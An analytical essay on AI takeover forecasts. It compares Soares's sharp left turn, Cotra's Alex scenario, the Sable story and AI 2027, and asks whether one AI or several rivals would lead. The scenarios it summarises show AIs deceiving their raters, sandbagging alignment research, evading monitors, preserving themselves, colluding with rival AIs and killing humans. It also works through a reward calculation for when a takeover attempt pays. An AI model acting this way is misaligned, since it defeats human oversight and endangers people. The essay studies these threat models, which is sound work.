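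Soares expects "some team" to get an AI that "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". This is a singleton-style forecast, and he argues for it only briefly. He reports a common objection that before a small team could build such an AI, a larger body such as a state would have a slightly worse one, good enough to keep any single system from taking control of the future. He replies that natural selection worked continuously and still produced humans, who broke sharply with earlier trends. Using machines, they fly far faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more cargo.

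He knew that people usually answer that natural selection did not work very intelligently, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, and that if humans' advantage was culture, AIs will arrive in a world that already has it. He declined to argue further, and said that people who don't believe in the hard problem certainly won't solve it.

His reply has another difficulty. Humans outran the other animals as a species, a large population with conflicting aims whose members went on to compete with each other. Evolution is therefore a precedent for one *kind* of mind leaving the others behind, but not for one AI leaving behind other AIs of the same kind.

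Suppose one company's system makes the sharp left turn a year before any rival's and comes out misaligned. No comparable AI can oppose it during that year. If any rival would need ten days to prepare a defence, an attack that takes less than 375 days succeeds in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The future then depends on this one system's goals, or on whether its developer notices the problem and can still switch it off. If the system comes out aligned instead, its developer has a year to do something about the other developers, which reopens the dispute about pivotal acts.

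Suppose instead that five similar systems make the turn within a month, one each week. The leader has 17 days to win, seven before the second system appears and ten more before that system can defend itself. A 30-day attack, which would have succeeded in the first case, now fails, but a five-day attack succeeds in both. The likely result is therefore several powerful systems that have to take account of each other if attacks are slow, and still one winner if they are fast.

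The claims about a simple core and uncorrected goals don't depend on which case is real. They describe how a system relates to its own training, so they would apply to each of the five separately. If Soares is right about them, all five systems could end up with goals their makers did not choose, and quite possibly a different goal for each. The systems might fight, bargain or combine, and none of these outcomes would necessarily leave room for people.

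Would having five systems at least improve the odds that one of them is on our side? Say that each has a 50 per cent chance of staying aligned, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

*1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97*

The chance that at least one system becomes misaligned is also 97 per cent, so it matters a great deal whether an aligned system can defend people against a misaligned one. The assumption that systems fail independently is also wrong if Soares is right. He thinks that alignment will fail *predictably*, for reasons that apply to any system trained in roughly the present way. Five companies using similar methods could then all fail together, in which case five systems would be no safer than one.

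The forecast requires a lone leader only for the part in which one system threatens the whole world by itself. That part depends heavily on the sudden jump in capabilities, which Krakovna and colleagues list as optional. As in Bostrom's account of takeoff, a shorter lead could be decisive if the transition is faster.

### How the idea served to judge other research

In a follow-up post, "On how various plans miss the hard bits", Soares asked whether each of several other researchers' alignment plans would deal with a sharp left turn. He wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them, so the post is better evidence of how he used the idea than of what they believed.

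One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares asked what would keep an AI truthful after the turn. He thought that building an AGI that reliably made as much diamond as possible would be an enormous advance, and truth is a much harder concept to specify than diamond.

Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge, involves training a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scans might decode vision quite well but become useless once the animals invented abstract mathematics. If the second system kept up with the first, it would have to make the sharp left turn too, and something would have to keep it honest as well.

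Soares was kinder to interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside an AI, though he doubted it would go far enough. He also credited John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful. If that is true, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an alien mind. Soares did not expect Wentworth's research to succeed, but he thought it at least addressed the right problem.

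Two of the plans came from writers who had moved the field towards many systems. Soares answered Drexler that separate AI services would either be too weak to matter or include one with enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. He added that somebody else's undivided system would take off and end the world before people with narrow tools could save it. This last point is a prediction about a race. It assumes that one system can outrun everyone using the safer kind, and it has little to do with goals failing to generalise.

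The imaginary Critch suggested that AGI developers should agree not to race. Soares replied that the chance for this had passed in about late 2015. He would still welcome such an alliance, because it would relieve some of the time pressure, but its members would still have to deal with developers outside it.

Research on relations between AI systems does badly by this test almost by definition, since Soares had located the central problem inside a single system. He complained that most of the field was working on other problems, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". Someone who expects a slower transition, with many systems at similar levels of capability, could review the same projects and find the neglect much less alarming.

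Soares also described a deeper objection, which he attributed to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. It holds that every step of training teaches an AI something about both how to act and what to aim for, so the two should improve together. Soares answered that many of an AI's gains will come from outside training. He compared this to humans, who get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Critics attacked that comparison the following year.

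### The dispute over evolution

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) attributed humanity's sudden rise to culture. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small changes in their genes reach the next generation. Culture removed this bottleneck by letting people pass on what they had learnt.

Pope's estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. In Pope's view, the jump came when people became able to pass on what they were already learning, and did not require a sudden improvement in brains.

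AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. Pope mentions an experimental method with an inner and an outer loop of learning, in which the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computing power, far less than a factor of a billion. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

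Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns. Its cars sometimes explode because the clowns used landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode.

He also rejects the story about condoms. In his view, each person learns throughout life, so a modern human and an ancient one are more like two separate training runs on different data than one system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. A difference between them is therefore weak evidence about what a single AI will do when it leaves its training environment.

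Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs could speed up AI research or run rapid cycles of data gathering in a field such as bioengineering. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and developers can already experiment with early versions of them. He compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capabilities, 88 pairs in all, and did not expect catastrophic interference in any pair. That is some reason to think alignment methods keep working through ordinary progress. But human researchers made all eleven advances, and Soares's forecast concerns a different kind of change.

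Pope said that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting AI development, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, called this quite a leap. He argued that if people had to discard every precedent whose mechanism they understood and which did not apply directly to AI, they would have to discard most arguments from precedent. This is a fair answer to Pope's strongest wording, but it doesn't address his calculation about culture.

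Pope's argument seriously weakens the historical case for a sudden jump. That case rests on the one known example of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and a single example is weak evidence when its most striking feature has a good explanation specific to it. Yudkowsky had expected this sort of criticism, and in item 15 of *AGI Ruin* he complains that sceptics give this example little weight and other evidence a great deal. Pope's argument does less to weaken the claim that reality corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals, because Yudkowsky also supports that claim with an argument from how training works.

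### Can alignment generalise further than capabilities?

Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge reversed Yudkowsky's slogan, arguing that people usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) illustrates this by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but does have an opinion about making one. An AI that learnt human preferences could likewise apply them to things that nobody can do yet, and could ask when it was unsure.

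Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, but thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out an important part of progress. Besides passing ideas on, people have to judge which ones are good and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI can do something similar in chess, where the rules determine who has won, or in formal mathematics, where software can check a proof. Law, military strategy and philosophy have no such checker, and people rely on their sense of whether an idea is coherent.

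In early 2025, he judged that no publicly available AI could do all of this to a significant degree. He understands the sharp left turn as the transition to AIs that can.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them pain, hunger and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraception and drugs that suppress appetite. People still have the drives she gave them, but they have created many options she never tested. An AI that kept making discoveries could change its situation in the same way, without anyone retraining it.

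Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that humanity has turned out rather well by the standard of natural selection, since humans are not extinct and still have children. Byrnes replies that whether Ev, the fictional stand-in for natural selection, should be disappointed depends on exactly what she wanted, which can't be settled because she is fictional. His point is that humans would have surprised her, and that a similar surprise might be unwelcome to the makers of an AI.

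Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, which AI developers don't have to do. Byrnes considers this a big difference, and it explains much of the disagreement. While people take part in every round of discovery, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, so the optimists have a strong case. Once AIs run the whole process alone, their good intentions have to last through repeated sets of unfamiliar choices. Byrnes expects developers to build such AIs eventually. He is unsure whether good motives would last, and leans towards pessimism.

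A reader of Byrnes's review expected steady progress to give developers time to correct each generation of models before the next. Byrnes replied that larger models, and even AIs that do AI research, are different from an AI that learns by itself. He pointed to humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

Byrnes shares most of Soares's worry about goals, but his version of the argument doesn't depend on a single leader. He says the system that takes off could be one AI or a group of AIs working together. He also expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he thinks people will squander the time. If rivals were only a few months behind, several projects would be going through the transition at once.

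## Takeover stories told about a single model

The sharp left turn is an abstract argument, but other writers have described the danger through stories that follow one AI from its training to the end of human control. Such a story lays out a mechanism, and a reader can ask whether it would still work if several developers had comparable AIs. The story can't show that only one AI will matter, because its author decided how many there would be.

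An early example is "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" (2022) by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, usually called the Clippy story. An experimental training run produces a model that has read about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. The model comes to think of itself as that AI, gets onto the internet and copies itself. Gwern makes the single model a premise of his plot, which is about how much could follow from one training run. A reader commenting on *GPT-5 writing a singularity scenario*, a later takeover story written almost entirely by an AI, had been looking for the best story of this kind ever since Gwern's.

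### Alex and its simplifications

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, used a story to make a more careful argument. Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. She argues that AIs are more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold:

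1. AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
2. A training method that she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks" keeps working on larger models and harder tasks, until the models can advance science by themselves.
3. Companies try hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

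Cotra thinks the second assumption is plausible. She adopts the first and third to find out what would happen if nobody made a special effort. She doesn't claim they are true, though she worries that competition could make them true.

Magma first trains Alex to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks such as maths puzzles, games, programming and business advice, and Magma adjusts it to earn more reward. Human judges decide many of the rewards, though in a game the reward may be the score. Cotra chose this method because developers already used all of its parts in 2022, so a team with enough computing power and money could have started straight away.

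Cotra simplifies the story in four ways. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run. Alex stays in a laboratory, away from the internet, until the company is ready to deploy it. Earlier AIs have not done much to speed up science or the economy. Alex is a single general scientist whose copies specialise later, unlike the separate AI services that Drexler had proposed.

Cotra said she did not expect things to go this way. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years in which companies train and use models at the same time. She chose this scenario because doing so made it "significantly simpler and easier to explain the high-level qualitative arguments", which she thought would broadly apply to more realistic cases. She also did not consider it far-fetched. She put the chance that AI would transform the world within ten years at more than 5 per cent, and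 thought that the sooner this happened, the more it would resemble the scenario. Some researchers she had talked to thought the scenario was likelier than she did but worried less about it, and she wanted to change their minds.

Cotra stipulates a single model. Her conclusion about takeover is conditional on three assumptions, none of which is that Magma is the only company with a model like Alex.

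### From reward to takeover

During training, Alex learns that it is a machine learning model, that people are rating it, and what those people like. Cotra calls this situational awareness. She thinks the basic facts would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall.

Alex then has a reason to deceive its raters. If they are wrong about something, it gets more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Cotra gives the example of an Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun but would get more reward for denying it. In general, Alex gets the most reward by looking as good as possible and ignoring what its makers intended whenever that increases its reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". If Magma hires more thoughtful raters or punishes the lies it finds, Alex will behave better in most situations,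 but it will still be playing the training game. In the laboratory this does limited harm, much like flattery from an ambitious employee.

The danger grows when Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more of them, and improve their own software, so they become more numerous and more capable. Magma's staff are soon like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward the copies for broad results such as profits.

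Eventually the copies could seize whatever determines their rewards and defend it against people. Suppose that obedient work earns Alex 80 per cent of the maximum reward, a successful takeover earns all of it, and a failed attempt earns nothing. An attempt then pays better than obedience once its chance of success, *p*, is above 80 per cent. Now suppose that Magma punishes failed attempts with a reward of −1. The condition becomes

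*p − (1 − p) > 0.8*

so *p* has to be above 90 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Cotra expects punishment to make Alex more patient. It waits for a better opportunity, and in the meantime Magma sees fewer warning signs.

The argument doesn't require Alex to care about reward. If Alex has picked up other goals, it could probably pursue those more freely without human control too. Cotra accepts that Alex might want to help people, but thinks it would be strange to rely on this. A benevolent Alex would have had to manipulate its raters to score well, just as an indifferent one would, so training would have done little to favour benevolence.

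Cotra's story has only one model, Alex, but it ends in an uprising by a huge population of Alex's copies. Cotra treats this "Alex civilization" as one side in a conflict because all the copies have an interest in escaping human control. That is plausible, but sharing the same code doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two copies of a chess program can still play against each other.

### If three companies each had an Alex

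Cotra's account of how training rewards deception, like Soares's argument about goals, applies to each model separately. If Magma and two competitors finished comparable models in the same month, all three models could therefore end up playing the training game.

Competition also makes the companies less cautious. If Magma caught Alex plotting, it could shut Alex down for good. But Cotra points out that unless Magma had a very large lead, another company would probably deploy a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one. Magma might therefore just punish Alex and carry on.

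On the other hand, Alex would find it harder to win. Cotra claims that her simplifications don't matter, but says in a footnote that the most important possible exception is a world with several models almost as intelligent as Alex. People could use those models to help supervise Alex, and the models might do this better than people can. The desire for reward that makes Alex dangerous could also lead a competitor's model to report Alex, if reporting earned it reward. This would work only while people still controlled that model's rewards, and the other models might gain more by joining Alex. Cotra thinks it is "far from straightforward" to build a reliable strategy on this idea, and is unsure whether there would be enough time.

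Using one model is a fairly harmless simplification for explaining why a model might try to take over. It is less suitable for judging whether the takeover would succeed, because it leaves out some of the things that might stop Alex.

Adding rivals doesn't always make people safer, however. In Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025), one company's model, U3, provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons. The two countries can hold each other back, but that doesn't protect them from an AI that sets them against each other. Clymer presents this single-model story as one way a takeover might happen.

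### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) to a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable differs from earlier AIs because it has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems.

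During the night Sable comes to see its restrictions as obstacles, and Galvanic's safeguards don't detect this. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies start to work together, and Sable gets one running unmonitored. It wants to become more intelligent, but it has an alignment problem of its own. More training might change its goals, and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to make improvements by hand. So Sable is not a superintelligence for most of the story, which it spends gathering money, computing power and influence over people.

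About five months after its release, Sable becomes mainly concerned with competing AI projects. It ruins rival companies' training runs, creates scandals and turns researchers against their employers, but it can't get into some military laboratories. It starts a pandemic to weaken human control while preserving the technology it still needs. Infected people develop cancer, and within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead. Every GPU in the world is used to run a smaller version of Sable that designs treatments, and so many workers have died that nobody resists automation any more.

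Three years after the first run, Sable understands its own workings. It improves itself repeatedly, becomes a superintelligence, and soon has no use for people. It probably kills them deliberately, but if not, they die as a side effect of its construction projects. In one version, waste heat from its power plants boils the oceans.

Sable has competitors from the start and defeats them in the course of the story. Its lead of several months gives it time to stop them from catching up, and the pandemic lets it use the world's computing power. In Bostrom's terms, it turns a temporary lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

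In an afterword to the story, Yudkowsky and Soares call its techniques and strategies speculative. They predict only the ending, that humanity loses to superintelligent AI if developers keep racing to build it. They compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where you can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, they say they chose the plot to show how the book's arguments fit together in one possible future, and that the book's first part makes the actual case. They say ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would have been more convincing, but they had neither the time nor the space. They also slowed this story down. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that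 the story could then have jumped almost straight to superintelligence.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object to this use of fiction in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the book offers vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables instead of the evidence readers would expect, and that one of its three parts is entirely about Sable. The afterword is a reasonable answer to critics who find a particular step of the plot far-fetched, but it also means the story can't count as evidence that one AI will get ahead of all the others.

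### Why there is only one Sable

On another page of the website, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons: "In part because it's realistic" and "In part because it's easier to write."

For the first reason, they point out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and ChatGPT were both basically alone in their class when they came out. Other developers had similar systems, but a small difference can matter enormously. They compare a nuclear reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new ones with a reaction in which it produces 1.02. If both reactions start with 1,000 neutrons, then after 100 generations

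*1,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 133*

*1,000 × 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7,245*

The first reaction dies out while the second explodes. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to how far humans surpassed other animals, as Soares did in 2022. Their best guess is that one or more similar thresholds lie between present AIs and AIs that can develop their own technologies.

If *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is right, one AI will probably cross the threshold first, but that doesn't mean it can keep others from crossing. ChatGPT was first, and by the book's own account other companies caught up later. In the reactor analogy, a second reactor whose neutron multiplication factor rises from 0.98 to 1.02 a month after the first will also explode. To stay alone, the first AI has to win or sabotage its rivals before they cross. Sable does this in the book's story, but the examples of ChatGPT and AlphaGo give no reason to expect it.

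The second reason is that a story about one AI is simpler to tell. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that competing companies might improve their AIs in lockstep, with no threshold, but they think a story about that would need a lot of distracting detail about factions of AIs and their internal politics. They also think it would end in much the same way: "It doesn't really matter whether it's one AI or a collection of AIs" if they are carrying out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense.

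They argue that one AI will probably get ahead and then, for convenience, assume that it does, because they don't think the alternative would change the outcome.

### Would three Sables change the ending?

If three companies ran comparable AIs on the same night and all three went wrong, each AI would want money, computers and influence that the other two also wanted. None could quietly sabotage the others' training, because the others would already be at its level and might be watching for it. If one secretly prepared a pandemic, the other two could warn people or develop countermeasures.

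Three plots are also harder to keep secret than one. If people have an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering each plot in time, they have about a 49 per cent chance of discovering at least one. Discovering one might lead governments to shut down all three AIs, but it might also teach the other two to be more careful. And if the AIs were similar enough to trust each other, they might carry out a single plot together.

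The reader who admired the Clippy story called the AI-written story, which also features an AI named Sable, the new champion of the genre. In the same discussion, someone wondered about other actors copying that Sable, since many organisations and countries would get hold of it and adapt it for themselves. A company's AI could gain rivals this way even if no competitor caught up.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch an opening in which AI progresses gradually, without a sudden leap. AIs take over more and more of the economy, and people patch each problem as it appears. Then, one Tuesday, the AIs become able to cut humanity out if they coordinate. The conclusion can therefore hold without a single leading AI, but the AIs now have to cooperate, and people have had years of experience with systems that sometimes misbehave. Someone could reasonably think the Tuesday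 story is less likely than the Sable story to end in extinction and still find it alarming.

### What reviewers said about the single AI

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which several companies' AIs compete, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He liked much of the book but not the Sable story, and objected most to the technique that makes Sable smarter the more machines it runs on. People who are moderately worried about AI expect many competing systems to improve over several years, whereas MIRI expects one system to go suddenly from safe to dangerous. He thought the book had invented a technology that produces exactly the future MIRI expects. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider the technique likely, this is their main disagreement with everybody else, and they should have spent more time defending it.

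Alexander asked why the technique should give one company's AI such a large advantage. He did not find the technique itself especially implausible, and it is reasonable to assume one more such advance, since AI companies often get better results by using more hardware and new training methods. But the fact that progress is common doesn't explain why one company's AI would get so far ahead. The website's guess about a threshold comes closer to explaining it.

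The technique may also be less important to the plot than Alexander thought. AI in Context, a video channel about AI, retold the story without it and explained its changes from the book in a list. In the book, Sable's machines are "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". In the video, Sable consists of many separate copies that reason in text, as most current models do. AI in Context concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. Its retelling drops the unified mind, but all the copies still come from one model.

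In her more critical review, *More Was Possible* (*Asterisk*, September 2025), Clara Collier thought the book's case rested on the belief that the danger will be a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. The book covers at length what such an AI would want but has very little on how it would come to exist, and it mentions fast takeoff in only two sentences of the introduction.

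Collier thinks the omission matters because it affects what governments should do. The book proposes that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. She thinks this proposal follows from the belief in one sudden, uncontrollable AI, and that people who expect gradual progress have reason to prefer other research and policies.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a longer response by another writer, also addresses her claims that MIRI's case relies on an intelligence explosion and that gradual progress would give people more than one chance. The Tuesday story supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since it reaches the same ending without a sudden leap. Collier was not persuaded. She found it very hard to believe that, without some radical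 break in progress, doom is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail. She seems right to doubt that doom is certain. With gradual progress and several comparable AIs, people have more opportunities to notice a problem and more systems that might help them, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that all of these fail.

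## AI 2027: a race that narrows to two projects

Rival AI companies play a larger part in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) than in the Sable story, where they are mainly there for Sable to sabotage. The scenario, published in April 2025, five months before the Sable story, describes month by month how companies automate their own AI research. It begins with many developers and narrows to two projects, one American and one Chinese.

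Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2019 that a single project could win even if AI took off slowly. For the AI 2027 scenario, he and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, says in its post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

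AI 2027 is meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said on a Lawfare podcast that each step was their best guess about what would most likely happen next. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They are much less sure of events after 2026, and think the advances of 2027 could plausibly come up to five times slower or faster. They are therefore predicting that something like the story's race, in which one American company pulls ahead, will happen. Cotra, by contrast, used one company and one model only to keep her explanation simple.

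### How OpenBrain pulls ahead

The leading company, given the fictional name OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025. It focuses on building AIs that are good at AI research, because automating more of its research lets it move faster. It wants to beat both its American rivals and the leading Chinese company, which also has a fictional name, DeepCent.

AI 2027 uses an AI R&D progress multiplier to track how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run. It covers only improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which grows at the normal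 rate, so with a multiplier of 10, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 with Agent-1. In January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, raises the multiplier to 3. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed.

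Even so, the multiplier only rises to 4. OpenBrain now has more programmers than it can use, but it is still short of computing power for experiments and people with "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running. Agent-3 acquires some of that taste through further training, and by June the multiplier is 10. Most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute much. They wake up each morning to find that the AIs have made another week of progress overnight.

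OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own use, so competitors can't use them to speed up their own research. This secrecy is important to the plot because rivals would get some of the same help if OpenBrain sold each model as soon as it was ready.

### How DeepCent stays in the race

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China has only about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, because the United States restricts chip exports. The Chinese government responds by starting to nationalise AI research, at first by making companies share information. Over the following year, the companies' best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool their algorithms, data and computers. More than 80 per cent of China's new chips go to a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

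This still leaves DeepCent with weaker models and therefore slower research. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2. They take less than two hours to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in small fragments from about 25 servers. The US president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do little serious damage because China has cut the data centre off from outside networks.

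| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's newest system | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Planning to steal OpenBrain's weights |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Getting the stolen Agent-2 to run efficiently |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
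| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |

Between mid-2026 and August 2027, DeepCent cuts OpenBrain's lead from six months to two. But by then OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress two and a half times as fast as DeepCent, and China has just lost its last spy in the company. China's leaders expect the gap to grow. They would like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested.

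### The other American companies

In July 2027 the other American companies release AIs nearly as good as the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. They realise they are losing and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president takes OpenBrain's side. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is far better than anything else on the market.

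By August, White House officials see the trailing companies mainly as a reserve of computer chips. They draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. If DeepCent threatened America's lead, the government would take the other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent would have 10 per cent.

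Then OpenBrain discovers that it may have lost control of its own AI, Agent-4, which arrives in September. Like Cotra's Alex, Agent-4 is really a population, with 300,000 copies that each think about 50 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain's staff use the name for the whole collective, which tries to preserve itself and gain influence even though a single copy doesn't mind being shut down. The collective plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

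The safety team finds suspicious signs, including that Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when random noise is added to the model, almost as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the work. In October, somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A new Oversight Committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. The story splits into two endings at this decision.

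### The race ending

In the first ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share one memory bank and work almost as a single mind. OpenBrain still monitors them, using a system that Agent-5 largely designed. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, who feel lost without it.

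DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. The US president refuses because America is winning.

DeepCent trails but stays in the race. In early 2028 its newest model, DeepCent-2, is mildly superhuman and misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humanity. Each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give their AIs factories, robots and armies.

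In 2029 the AIs propose a peace under which both countries will replace their old AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want everyone to flourish, but it serves the two AIs that designed it, and it has no rival. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Consensus-1 is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it comes about through a merger. Agent-5 is months ahead of DeepCent-2 and still prefers a deal to a fight. Whether or not real AIs could strike such a bargain, AI 2027 makes two separate predictions, that the race will narrow to two projects and that a single ruler will then emerge by agreement between their AIs.

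### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory bank, so Agent-4's copies have to message each other in English. Investigators then question several copies in isolation, and the copies contradict each other. It turns out that Agent-4 had hidden discoveries of its own that would have helped people understand AIs like itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

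In this ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. This makes it much easier to supervise but lowers the multiplier to about 20, from 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent starts to catch up, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept token payments and agree not to sue in exchange for a place in the merged project. Tech executives sit on its Oversight Committee with government officials.

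A government order eliminates OpenBrain's American rivals just after OpenBrain has slowed down. In July, the speed of OpenBrain's research had left them uncompetitive but had not put them out of business. Reducing the American field to one company takes a president who is afraid of China and executives willing to give up their companies' independence.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of about the same ability by December 2027, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. By February 2028, AI is speeding up OpenBrain's AI research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40 per cent. OpenBrain's aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028.

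In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits that it is misaligned and offers a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. Once again the AIs design a Consensus-1, this time to enforce their treaty, and both countries begin to install chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing only the public version of the deal.

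The authors thought the race ending was more plausible and wrote it first. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control, starting from the same branching point. They don't recommend either course. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### Why there is one American leader

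AI 2027 invents the name "OpenBrain" for the leading company to avoid singling out a real one, and a reader who expects Google or Anthropic to lead can substitute that name. The company's initial lead of three to nine months is a guess about the industry. AI 2027 does argue for its claim that such a lead will come to matter enormously.

Some critics thought AI 2027 was too quick to assume a single leading American company. In a reply that Gatlen Culp quotes in his response to the scenario, Alexander points out that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead. He also expects a very rapid intelligence explosion, in which "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities".

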